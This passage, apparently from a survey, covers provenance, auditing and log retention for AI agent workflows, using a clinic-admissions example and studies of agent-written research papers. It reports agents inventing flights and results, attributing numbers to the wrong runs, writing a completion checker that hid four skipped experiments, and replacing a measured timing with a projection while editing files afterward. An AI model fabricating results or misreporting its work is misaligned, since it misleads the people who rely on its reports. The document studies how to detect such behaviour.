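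Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced a result from what supports it, and they test each relation differently. To test for influence, someone removes or changes the earlier item, reruns the step and checks whether the result changes. Testing for support requires no knowledge of the run, because someone only has to read the two items and judge whether the first, if true, justifies the second.

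The timeout at clinic 6 influenced the table, because the script would have stored 40 if the clinic had replied. But the timeout doesn't support the claim that the clinic admitted 100 patients, or any other number.

A source can also support a value without having influenced it. Suppose clinic 1 keeps a paper register that shows 82 admissions for the day. The register supports the first row of the table, although no agent in the run read it. The same can happen within a run, when an agent retrieves a document that justifies its answer but would have given the same answer from its training alone.

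A claim can also come from a source that doesn't support it. If the writing agent had read 82 in the table and typed 28 in the report, the wrong figure would still have come from the first row. Wang and colleagues single out this case because a check that only tests whether a claim has a source would miss it.

The support test assumes the earlier item is true, so it is easy to misuse. The table's sixth row, if true, fully supports the report's figure for clinic 6, but that row is based only on a timeout. A reviewer who checks the report only against the table would find full support for a false number, so the reviewer has to repeat the test at each earlier link until they reach an external source.

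A harness can record which items a step received and produced, but logging those events in more detail doesn't establish whether an input influenced an output or supports it. Establishing influence usually takes a rerun, and establishing support takes a person's or a model's judgment. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers of auditable agents to log at the step level and spend their remaining effort on reruns and clear rules for judging support. They rank an agent's own citations as the weakest links, because a citation records only that the agent asserted support. They also found that none of the 25 benchmark entries in their catalogue tests the complete chain, from evidence and tool results to final answers and later repairs.

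### Building the graph for real workflows

Souza and colleagues created PROV-AGENT, which extends PROV to workflows that combine AI agents with ordinary scientific software. Some agent frameworks already saved prompts and responses, but typically apart from the records of the rest of the workflow. PROV-AGENT puts both sets of records in one graph. It treats each model call as an activity that uses a prompt and generates a response. If a tool relies on that response, the graph links the tool's run to the model call. The graph also records the agent's decision as data that later steps can use.

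To collect these links, a developer adds a one-line marker to each tool's code so the software saves the tool's inputs and outputs every time the tool runs. A wrapper around the model saves the prompt, the response and settings such as the model's name.

The researchers' example is a metal 3D printer that builds a part layer by layer. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effect of several control settings for the next one, and a separate routine scores the predictions. An agent running GPT-4o then chooses among them. Each decision feeds into the next, so a bad choice can affect all the layers above it. The researchers describe five queries on the resulting graph. One traces a decision back to the original sensor data, another retrieves the prompt and response behind a surprising decision, and a third follows an error forward to everything it affected.

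Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so they used a workflow that imitated the planned one. They showed that the queries are possible but did not measure how often engineers using them find the true cause of an error. The markers record a tool's inputs and outputs but not the steps inside it, so they would not capture a fallback like the one in the clinic script.

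Kim and colleagues chose a different approach for LEDGER, which needs no changes to the agent or its tools. It collects the transcript of a programming agent's session and builds a graph from that. Part of the graph comes from ordinary code that parses the transcript, and a language model infers the rest:

| Part of the graph | What it contains | How LEDGER obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace records | Messages, tool calls, results and times | Code parses the transcript |
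| Evidence nodes | Single units of work, such as a command with its output, and artifacts such as a plot | A model groups the trace records |
| Workflow nodes | Phases of the task, such as inspecting data or validating a result | A model groups the evidence nodes |
| Edges | Relations such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports" | A model selects them |

A reviewer who follows a "supports" edge from a claim to a file is therefore relying on a model's inference that the file supports the claim. For the clinic report, a model could reasonably draw such an edge from the saved table to the mean without checking where the sixth row came from. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred parts of the graph can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. Their interface keeps the trace records next to the graph so a reviewer can compare the two.

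The evidence for LEDGER is two case studies, both with GPT-5.5 in Codex. In one, the agent analysed hourly air-quality measurements. Its first script failed because an optional software package was missing. The graph linked that failure to the repair, the successful second run, and the tables and plot behind the final report.

In the other, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. After the function passed its first test, the agent noticed a problem with missing nodes, fixed it and wrote another test. The finished code is a single function, but the graph shows which test covered which behaviour. These examples make it plausible that the graph would save a reviewer time. Kim and colleagues did not test whether reviewers catch more errors with the graph, or whether the same session produces the same graph twice.

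### When a model retypes the data

Links between individual figures are easiest to record when software moves the data. An agent can pass a table by reference, sending the location of a file for the next agent to open, or a model can read the table and retype it in its own message. In the clinic run, the analysing agent opened the saved file, but the writing agent typed the six rows into the report. A harness can record that the table went into the model and the report came out, but it can't record which cell each number came from, and any of the numbers could have changed when the model retyped them.

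Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, measured this kind of loss at AwardWise, a service that helps people find flights they can book with loyalty points. The study compares two designs for answering follow-up requests such as "only morning departures":

- In the retyping design, the flight records go into the model's input. The model filters them itself and writes out the resulting table at every turn.
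- In the bypass design, which the company uses, the records stay in storage. The model translates the request into filter settings, ordinary code applies them, and the rows go directly to the user's screen.

Both designs used the same saved results from real flight searches, so differences in the data could not affect the comparison. Hoang ran 24 scripted dialogues three times in each design with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave 339 scored turns per design. A turn counted as fully correct only if the table had the right number of rows and every scored field matched. The bypass design produced 313 fully correct turns (92.3%), and the retyping design produced 155 (45.7%). The confidence interval for the difference is 35.7 to 57.1 percentage points.

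Under this rule, a table with one missing row scores the same as an empty one. With partial credit for matching fields, the averages were 98.2% and 82.7%, so most of what the model typed was accurate. The strict rule still makes sense for this service, because a traveller can't notice that a flight is missing from a list.

Hoang then varied only the length of the table. For each of six routes, the model received the first 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 flights from a fixed list and had to show the afternoon departures. Each design had 18 runs at each length:

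| Flights in the table | Correct with retyping | Correct with bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 100% |
| 25 | 44% | 100% |
| 50 | 39% | 100% |
| 100 | 6% | 100% |

In most failures on long tables, the model listed real flights but the wrong set. In one dialogue, it listed only 55 of the 74 matching flights. When the next request asked for afternoon departures only, it worked from its own shortened list and returned 45 flights, although the correct answer had 11. From then on, a backward trace would reach the model's faulty list before the search results. The model also altered some flight numbers, such as changing BR62 to BR68.

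Errors tended to follow one another. In the retyping design, 71.9% of turns that followed a failed turn also failed, compared with 31.4% of those that followed a correct one. Part of the difference is probably because a long table makes every turn of a dialogue difficult. Hoang traced the incorrect values back to their sources and found that at most 30% of the traceable failures came from an earlier faulty table.

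The bypass design also made mistakes, but they are easier to diagnose. In 22 of its 26 failed turns, the model chose the wrong filter settings, so the user received real flights from the wrong selection. A log that includes tool-call arguments would contain those settings, and a reviewer could compare them with the request.

Stronger models can retype longer tables. Over the same 24 dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.0% with retyping and 92.6% with bypass. With a table of 198 flights, it got half of its answers right, while Flash got none. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse than Flash with retyping, at 17.4% and 27.1%. All four are older models, so the lengths at which they fail are a poor guide to the limits of the best current ones. Any model could change any field when it retypes a table, a risk avoided when software copies the rows.

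### Flights that did not exist

The most misleading answers in the study came from runs in which the model had no flights to retype. The workflow checks that it has all the details it needs before searching. In some early runs this check passed, but the planning agent never called the search agent.

In one of these dialogues, a search for flights from London to Rome should have returned 48 records. The next request was for flights under 10,800 points. There were 27, all priced at 7,500 points, but the model's answer listed two others, BA234 for 10,000 points and VS123 for 9,500. Neither was in the saved results. The model then handled five more requests, including one for morning departures and one for the cheapest option, by filtering these two made-up flights.

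This is a placeholder step because later turns used the two flights as search results although no search had taken place. Tracing BA234 backward would lead through the earlier replies to the message where the flight first appeared and end there without a source. In the bypass design, the screen took its table rows from storage. When the same failure occurred there, storage contained no rows, so the table was empty and a user who saw it could search again.

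The prompt was partly to blame because some of its examples taught the model to answer without searching. Hoang corrected it before the main experiments, but the model still invented tables, averaging 1.4 rows, in 19 later turns where it had no flight data. In both periods, it invented tables only when it had not received the one the user was asking about. Its errors with long tables were omissions and wrong selections. Skipped searches explain little of the difference between the two designs, since excluding the affected runs raises the retyping design's score only from 45.7% to 47.4%.

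Hoang is affiliated with AwardWise, the only company whose system the study examines, and the design that performed better is the one AwardWise uses. The dialogues came from Hoang's demonstrations, not from customers, and covered only flights. Contracts with the data suppliers prevent the company from publishing the flight records, so outsiders can't repeat the test on them.

The answer key is another weak point. Hoang produced it with the same filter code that the bypass design uses, so a bug in that code could make correct answers from the retyping design look wrong. As a partial safeguard, Hoang compared the key with row counts worked out by hand. Hoang also examined all 99 retyping failures from a related test of table size, and reports three errors found and corrected in the key. It remains unexplained why the retyping design's score on the unchanged dialogues fell by six points after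 a set of fixes that should have raised it.

The gap of 46.6 points also cannot be attributed to retyping alone, because the model in the retyping design had to filter the flights as well as type them, while code did the filtering in the bypass design. A design in which code filters the rows and the model only types them out would separate the two effects, but Hoang did not test one. The size test rules out another explanation, that the model was building on an earlier faulty table, because it scored only the first request after each search.

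Despite these limits, the study supports the simple precaution of having software carry tables from one agent to the next. In the clinic run, the writing agent could write the sentence about the mean and leave a marker where the table belongs, and software could then insert the rows from the saved file. The invented 100 would still reach the report, but its cell would link to the sixth row of the saved table. If the reviewer also had links between individual figures, they could follow those back to the fallback line. If the writing agent has already typed the numbers, the reviewer has to recover the link from the report to the saved table by matching the report's figures with the run's files.

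## Checking the numbers in a report against the files of its run

Someone checking a report's figures against the run's files needs to find out whether each number appears in the files, whether it belongs to the result its sentence describes, and whether the run produced that result properly.

Suppose the analysing agent had saved its mean in a results file. If the report gave the mean as 87.4, a search of the files would find no match. If it gave 91.0, the search would find a match, but only because clinic 5 admitted 91 patients. The reported figure, 93.3, would match the saved mean, but that mean is wrong because the agent included the invented 100 in its calculation.

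Reporting 91.0 as the mean would be misattribution, which is presenting a value from the run's files as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. Reporting a value that no step measured, retrieved or computed, such as the 100, is fabrication. The two errors need different remedies, because having software copy the numbers into the report prevents only misattribution.

### A benchmark of 135 papers

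*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents work on fifteen open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. For each problem, a scientist proposed a follow-up to one of their own papers and set the conditions it had to meet. The agents had no time limit. Their instructions required every number in the paper to trace to a log entry.

GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, graded each of the 135 submissions four times. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The judge found a mismatch between the paper and its code in 90 submissions, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

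A report can falsely claim that work is complete even if none of its results are invented. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from that program instead of the plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews.

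### Real numbers in the wrong place

The benchmark's public release includes the agents' working files, which allowed Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, to check individual numbers. They took 256 numbers from 18 submissions. For each one, an annotator read the surrounding text and the best-matching entries in the files, and could open other files. Forty-five turned out to be settings or extraction errors. The other 211 were reported results:

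| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | An entry gives this value for the result the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for something else, such as another experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| Not found | No entry in the available files supports the value | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) existed somewhere in the agent's files. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved, and weighting to correct for this lowers the share to 81%.

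One paper reported a fidelity (a measure of how closely a quantum state matches its target) of 0.9992 for its new method, but that value came from the baseline run. Others reported a standard deviation as a mean, or a single run's result as the average of several runs. The six numbers without a source may have been computed by an agent but not saved, or quoted from earlier literature, so they are not necessarily fabrications.

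A second annotator labeled 48 of the numbers independently and agreed on 45. Both annotators belonged to the research team.

The label "wrong source" doesn't establish how the agent got a number. In one paper, a multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The agent could have copied the number from that line or made it up. Chance matches are common because a run's files contain so many values. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted the last digit of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched some entry. At that rate, 53 invented numbers would produce about 47 matches, which is how many the annotators found.

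This comparison is rough, because the altered numbers were close to real ones and may match more often than numbers an agent makes up. The recurring patterns are better evidence of misattribution, since a four-digit match with the same metric in the baseline run is unlikely to be due to chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that few of the matches were with unrelated lines, but they don't count the cases in each pattern. Misattribution was probably common in these papers, but some of the 47 numbers may have been invented.

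### Two figures of about 80%

An earlier study, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), is a common source for the claim that agents usually fabricate results. It reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. The figure comes from a test of Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten of the benchmark's 201 open-ended machine-learning research tasks. In eight of the ten, language models acting as judges found that the results rested on synthetic or placeholder data. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%.

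The judges had the code and the execution logs. In one case, a human reviewer had doubted a paper because its scores were unrealistic, and a judge found the simulated data in the code. The logs showed that the agent had failed to run the experiment and had generated results instead. Agents did this even when they were instructed not to.

The three studies counted different things:

| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
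|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Research tasks | Results that rested on synthetic or placeholder data | 8 of 10 |
| Lee and colleagues | Submitted papers | Papers that failed at least one integrity criterion | 114 of 135 |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Unsupported numbers | Values that occurred in the files, but not for the result described | 47 of 53 |

The 80% from 2025 and the 81% from 2026 therefore don't conflict, and they could describe the same agent. If an agent saved simulated results in a file and reported them accurately, Chen and colleagues would count the task as a failure. Alfaqeeh and colleagues would label the numbers traceable, because the file gives those values for the results the paper describes, so they wouldn't include them in the group of 53.

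### How the checker works

Reading 256 numbers by hand is slow, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a checker that uses no language model:

1. It collects the numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts, indices and years. With each number it stores the nearby words, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table.
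2. It collects the values in the run's machine-written result files, along with the words that identify each one, such as a column heading or file name. It leaves out the agent's prose and code, because a number written there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It looks for file values that round to the reported number, ignoring large blocks of raw data.
4. It scores how well the words around each matching value fit the words around the reported number.
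5. It repeats the matching and scoring for ten decoys, which are false values close to the reported one.

For a number with *d* decimal places, a file value matches if

|file value − reported value| ≤ 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages, the checker also tries the file value multiplied by 100. If *C* is the set of words around the reported number and *E* the set attached to the file value, the score is

score = |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

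Here |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two sets share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of distinct words across both. Suppose the words around 93.3 in the clinic report are "mean", "daily", "admissions", "six" and "clinics", and the file value has the words "mean", "admissions" and "summary". The sets share two words and contain six distinct words, so the score is 2 ÷ (√6 × √5), or about 0.37. If several file values match, the checker keeps the highest score.

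The decoys differ from the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in its last decimal place, in both directions. The checker then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) ÷ 11

It certifies a number if the score is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. If no decoy scores as high, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. A single decoy with a score that high raises p to about 0.18, so the number is not certified.

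One paper in the sample gives an entropy of 0.8749 bits. Two values in the run's files match this number, and the better match is 0.87487, under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". It differs from the reported number by 0.00003, within the allowed 0.00005, and scores 0.38. None of the decoys, which range from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scores as high, so the checker certifies the number. The annotator also judged it traceable.

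Another paper reports 0.1000 for an encoder, a component that converts sensor data into a form a model can use. This value matches 24 entries, so a plain search would accept it. The best-scoring entry, a training setting, scores 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker does not certify the number. The annotator labeled it "wrong source".

Shared words can also cause the checker to accept a wrong number. Suppose the clinic report had given the mean as 91.0, and the table was in a file called "clinics" under the heading "daily admissions". Those three words also appear around the reported number. If we ignore the row label, clinic 5's count would score 3 ÷ (√5 × √5), or 0.6, which is higher than the score for the real mean. No decoy between 90.0 and 92.0 would match anything in the table, so the checker would certify the wrong number. The formula gives no extra weight to "mean", the word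 that matters here.

### What a certificate is worth

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested the checker on the numbers they had labeled, including a held-out sample from submissions they had not used during development. Matching by value alone accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the development sample and 87% in the held-out one. The full checker certified 85 numbers across both samples, of which 78 (92%) were traceable, including 27 of the 29 it certified in the held-out sample. They had fixed the two thresholds before labeling any numbers, so they couldn't have tuned them to the labels.

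The word score and the decoys catch different errors. With the word score alone, 92% of certified numbers were traceable, but the checker also certified 18.9% of the numbers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Adding the decoys cut that share to 1.3%, though the checker also certified fewer traceable numbers.

The checker certified only 23% of the numbers in the held-out sample, after weighting. Of the 31 it didn't certify, 19 were traceable, or 57% after weighting. These figures imply that about 34% of all reported numbers were unsupported. The share is about 5% among certified numbers and 43% among uncertified ones. Since 43% is not much higher than the overall 34%, a missing certificate is weak grounds for suspicion.

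The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases it found the correct entry, but the score was slightly too low, usually because the sentence reported several numbers. In 18 cases another entry scored higher, and in 6 a decoy matched equally well.

A workflow that deletes whatever it can't verify will also delete some good data. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an automated research system that blanks any table number it can't trace to a measurement. The system misread thousands separators, which turned 13,365,000 into "13,---,000", and one paper lost 24 real values this way before the researchers fixed the bug. The system also didn't edit the surrounding text, so a paper could state a number in a sentence that was blank in the table.

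Much of this matching would be unnecessary if agents recorded the source of each claim as they wrote it. In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose that each claim become a separate record naming the evidence file, field and extracted value. If a draft claimed an improvement of 4.2 percentage points and the experiment log showed a smaller one, a program could compare the two values and mark the claim unsupported. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that nobody had built or tested such a checker for this design. Their own checker works on the files that agents already leave behind.

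### A language model as checker

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labeling guide, text and candidate entries that the annotators had seen. Claude accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the checker did, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. All 19 were real values from the wrong source, which is the hardest error for a reader of the report to notice.

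The checker and the model work well together. Of 129 numbers not used for tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. When the checker did not certify a number but the model accepted it, the model was right 80% of the time. The researchers recommend that the checker certify what it can, the model sort the rest, and a person make the final decision on those.

They also ran the checker alone on 99 of the benchmark's submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The average for GPT-6 Astra is based on four papers.

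Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the nine agents. Its checked papers met 93% of the judge's integrity criteria on average, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers, an unusual combination. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge may have examined only a few headline results, since it applied an average of 2.4 criteria on traceable numbers to each submission. They read 14 of the agent's uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable but sat in crowded sentences, while others appeared in no file.

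### A second judge passes twice as many

The count of 114 integrity failures depends partly on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the benchmark's own instructions and criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, while the first judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that it had passed. The judges also ran in different harnesses with different access to files, so the disagreement may not be due only to the models. Nobody settled the disputed criteria by hand, so it isn't known which judge was more accurate.

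The pass rule magnifies small differences between judges. Each submission had to meet all of about 18 integrity criteria. If a submission had a 95% chance of meeting each one, and the chances were independent, it would pass 40% of the time. At 98% per criterion, it would pass 70% of the time. Lee and colleagues also report results under a looser rule that requires meeting only 90% of the criteria. Under that rule, 31 of the 135 submissions pass the integrity check instead of 21.

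A judge's verdict on the same submission can also change from one run to the next. In a test by Lee and colleagues on 52 submissions, GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict in all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. This greater consistency was one reason they chose GPT-6 Astra as the main judge.

The ranking of agents held up better than the pass rates. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, rated OpenAI's agents highest, and Claude Opus 5.5 also found the fewest faults in OpenAI's submissions, followed by Anthropic's and then those of the open-weight models. This agreement makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra's ranking came from favouring its own company's work. Relative to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between the companies was small enough to be chance.

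### When the file itself is wrong

The checker would not examine the 100 in the clinic report, because it skips whole numbers. If the report had printed 100.0, the checker would have found the value in the saved table, in the row for clinic 6 under the heading "daily admissions". Those labels would fit the report's wording, and no decoy between 99.0 and 101.0 would match anything. The checker would therefore certify both the invented number and the mean of 93.3.

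Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate establishes that a recorded result supports the number, but that the experiment behind the result may still be flawed. Their study therefore can't measure how often agents saved invented data. The benchmark's judge had access to the code and found hard-coded results in only two submissions, which suggests that this kind of invention was rare there, unless the judge missed many cases.

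*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models' behaviour, includes an audit in which 24 checks recalculated its main results from raw files. All of them matched, but the paper warns that this cannot establish that a measurement was valid, because a mislabeled response would produce the same wrong result again and count as a match.

Running the code again tests more, but it can still miss a false description of the work. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, audited 96 repositories of code and reports that an automated research system had produced. A new run reproduced the reported results in 33 repositories, but eight of those had a fault in the code, such as a method that differed from the one in the report. An automated reading of the code caught seven of the eight. One repository in the audit credited an improvement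 to one way of adding features to the data, but its evaluation code used a different technique.

*ReproBridge* describes an agent that replaced the recorded time for one pass through the training data with a projection for the full dataset. The execution record showed about 32.5 seconds, but the agent reported 206 seconds and edited files after the program had ended. Comparing the report with the edited files might not have revealed the substitution, which only the evidence of execution could expose.

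The same study measured how well models detect such problems when they have the code, the outputs and the execution record. Two people reviewed 818 reproduction results from eight papers and judged 39 invalid. GPT-5.6 Sol had flagged 31 of the 39, along with 4 of the 779 valid results. Claude Opus 5 had flagged 24 of the 39 and also 4 valid results.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the likelihood ratio is 79.5% ÷ 0.5%, or about 155, so a flag would raise a 10% chance of an invalid result to about 95%. The ratio is imprecise because there were only four false alarms and many of the results came from the same runs. It is still far above the ratio of about 5 that Luo and colleagues' auditor achieved with logs and code, though the tasks and models differed.

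For the clinic report, the corresponding record is the log of the script's six requests, which includes the timeout.

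## Local execution and logs the user keeps

The log of the script's six requests can show where the 100 came from, if someone still has it when the question comes up. That depends on where the software wrote the log and who decides when to delete it. Calling a workflow "local" can mean that the model runs on the user's machine, that the tools and code run there, or that the log stays there. Any one of these can be true without the others.

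### Three meanings of "local"

Most people who run Claude Code or Codex on a laptop combine local tools with a remote model. Claude Code runs commands on the user's machine and, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, sends the prompts over the network to the model. The same document describes a web version whose sessions run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex can instead use a model on the user's own computer through Ollama or LM Studio, two programs for running downloadable models.

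| Model | Tools and code | Log | Example | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Remote | Remote | Claude Code on the web | Whatever the service displays or exports |
| Remote | Remote | Local copy | A hosted agent whose events the user downloads | The recorded events, and any files the user downloaded in time |
| Remote | Local | Remote | A hosted agent that runs its tools on the customer's machines | The files directly, and the events through the service |
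| Remote | Local | Local | Claude Code or Codex on a laptop | Every tool call and file, but only the text that the model returned |
| Local | Local | Local | Codex with a downloaded model | The same, plus the model's weights and, with extra software, its internal activity |

Data still leaves the machine when tools run locally. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes the arrangement in the third row, in which a program on the customer's computers collects each tool call, runs it and sends back the result. The tool's inputs and outputs go to Anthropic because the model uses them to generate its next step.

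With a remote model, the user can't record the computation that turned a prompt into a reply, and can't count on having the model's full written reasoning either. Kim and colleagues found reasoning summaries for only some steps in Codex transcripts. This gap does little harm in the clinic case, because the fallback line is in a script the user can open, but it would matter more to someone asking why the model wrote that line.

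### The argument for keeping a copy

The case for local logs rests on four premises:

1. An audit needs the raw records of a run as well as any summary of them.
2. A hosted service may show only a summary, delete the workspace where the code ran, or let its records expire.
3. A copy that the user holds is always accessible, lasts as long as the user wants and is complete.
4. Running the tools locally also preserves the files, code and environment needed to run a step again.

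If all four premises are true, anyone who might have to audit a run should keep its log and preferably run its tools locally. The premise that audits need raw records is well supported, except where a reader can check the answer directly. Luo and colleagues' auditor did no better than chance until it had the logs and code. The other three premises depend on how current products behave.

### What hosted services keep

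Some hosted services keep the records an auditor needs. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own infrastructure, keeps each session's event history, and users can fetch it in full, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the history as an append-only log (one that software adds to but never rewrites) of every model call, tool call and result. A user could read the fetching agent's script a year later without having saved a copy.

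Other services keep almost nothing. Apache's *Agent Runtime Trace* documents a tool for trying out agents. The tool holds the trace of a run in memory, sends it to the user with the result, and stores no copy on the server. It cuts off each message at 4 kilobytes and stops recording after 2,000 events, marking both kinds of cut so a reader can tell that something is missing. But the trace would not contain the timeout at clinic 6 if that were event 2,001.

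The largest providers fall between these extremes, and their retention rules differ by feature. The periods below come from Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's guide to data in its API, the interface other software uses to call its models. A container is an isolated workspace on the provider's computers where an agent's code runs.

| Feature | What remains, and for how long | Does zero retention prevent this? |
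|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Managed Agents | Session transcript, until the customer deletes it | No |
| Anthropic, code execution | Container data, up to 30 days | No |
| Anthropic, batch processing | Job data, 29 days | No |
| OpenAI, Responses | Model responses, at least 30 days | Yes |
| OpenAI, Conversations | Conversation, until the customer deletes it | No |
| OpenAI, hosted containers | Files, until the container expires or the customer deletes it | Not while the container is active |

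The containers are the weak point for an audit, because a transcript can outlast the files and programs it describes.

Under zero data retention, the provider stores no prompts or responses after it has answered a request. This suits organisations with confidential data, but it can make the customer's own log the only record. As the table shows, some features store data even under this arrangement, and Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it.

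Data that a provider retains may also be of no use to the user, because retention does not in itself give the user a file to open. OpenAI keeps API traffic for up to 30 days in logs used to detect abuse. Anthropic keeps Claude Code data for five years if a consumer agrees to let the company use it to improve models.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* now requires data from its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, to be stored for at least 30 days and then automatically deleted, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Eligible business customers can temporarily use the Fable models without this storage. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had taken a different approach. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the content stays on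 infrastructure the customer controls while OpenAI's automated checks look for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* then announced a similar option that keeps the data in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys.

Both systems let customers keep records that the provider would otherwise hold. But the companies designed the systems to detect misuse, so customers can't assume they will serve as an archive. Anthropic's version analyses a rolling window of traffic, which may not go back a year or include a table that a script saved to disk.

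Hosted services can also close. OpenAI shut down its Videos API on 24 September 2026. According to its guide, the earlier retention periods do not guarantee access to downloads after that date.

A hosted log can be complete, which is a fair objection to the claim that an audit requires local execution. It is a weaker objection to keeping a copy, because a user who downloads the full event history of a hosted session has the same evidence as a user whose harness wrote the log to a laptop, and no longer depends on the provider's terms.

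### What coding agents write to disk

Local transcripts are easy to open. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's data folder says that anything passing through a tool is saved in a plaintext transcript, including file contents and command output. The transcript can also hold the standing instructions and tool definitions given to the model. According to *Codex CLI Rollout Files* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex records the model's messages, shell commands and their output, file changes, web searches and the user's approvals. Each line of the file is one event, so ordinary search tools can find every command an agent ran. A version from April 2026 also records which agent started which.

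Keeping the logs takes more care. By default, Claude Code keeps them for 30 days, which is no longer than OpenAI keeps responses. In *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code*, tsukuboshi (2026) describes looking for sessions more than a month old and finding none. Willison (2025), who had 379 megabytes of transcripts, recommends setting the limit to 99,999 days, or 274 years. Claude Code normally keeps sessions of any age if the user started or last continued them in Anthropic's desktop app. According to Vaughan, Codex did not archive old sessions automatically in April, though one option turns recording off.

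A company may have a record of a local session for longer than the employee who ran it. Anthropic's Compliance API lets organisations retrieve transcripts of sessions on users' machines. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years unless the organisation has set a different period or has zero retention for the sessions. An employee whose local file is gone could therefore ask the employer for a copy.

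Completeness is the weakest part of the claim for local logs. Some gaps concern what the software saves:

- **Temporary files.** Claude Code gives some sessions a scratch folder for intermediate results and helper scripts. Anthropic warns that the operating system can clear it early, for instance on restart. The transcript would still contain the text of a script the agent wrote there, but the results might be gone.
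- **Web pages.** Vaughan lists search queries and summaries of results among the items in a Codex transcript, but not the full pages. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, Codex normally searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of the live web, so a reviewer who visits a page may see a different version from the one the agent used.
- **Exported telemetry.** Codex can send records to a monitoring system in OpenTelemetry's format. OpenAI leaves this off by default, removes the text of user prompts unless the user opts in, and includes only a snippet of each tool's output. A company that keeps only the export has less than the laptop has.

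For the clinic report, the most important gap is what happens inside the script, because the transcript includes the timeout only if the script printed it. To make sure the timeout is recorded, the user needs to either have the script save each reply and error or send its requests through a proxy, a program that relays network traffic and can log it.

The exact input to each model call can also be hard to recover, because the harness assembles it from instructions, earlier messages and retrieved documents. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), an unsigned blog post, recommends saving this input just before the call, the only moment when all of it exists in one place.

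### Running a step again

A log shows what a step received and returned, but repeating the step requires more than that record. Tahir (2026), in *Your Agents Need a Save Button*, points out that a trace usually lacks the variables, files, code and environment that produced its events. Tahir co-founded ZenML, whose tool Kitaru saves this material at checkpoints during a run.

He demonstrated it on a customer-support agent that had looked up a policy and decided to refer a case to a human. He first restarted the run from a saved point with a cheaper model. Kitaru reused the first three checkpoints, and the agent reached the same decision. He then kept the original model but replaced the policy lookup with a function that returned a different policy. This time the agent decided to answer the customer directly, so the policy had influenced the decision.

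One replay is weak evidence of how a model performs in general. The cheaper model did well on a single case, but when Tahir had it tested on a larger group of past cases, an AI that analyzed the results advised against switching to it. He didn't say how many cases failed.

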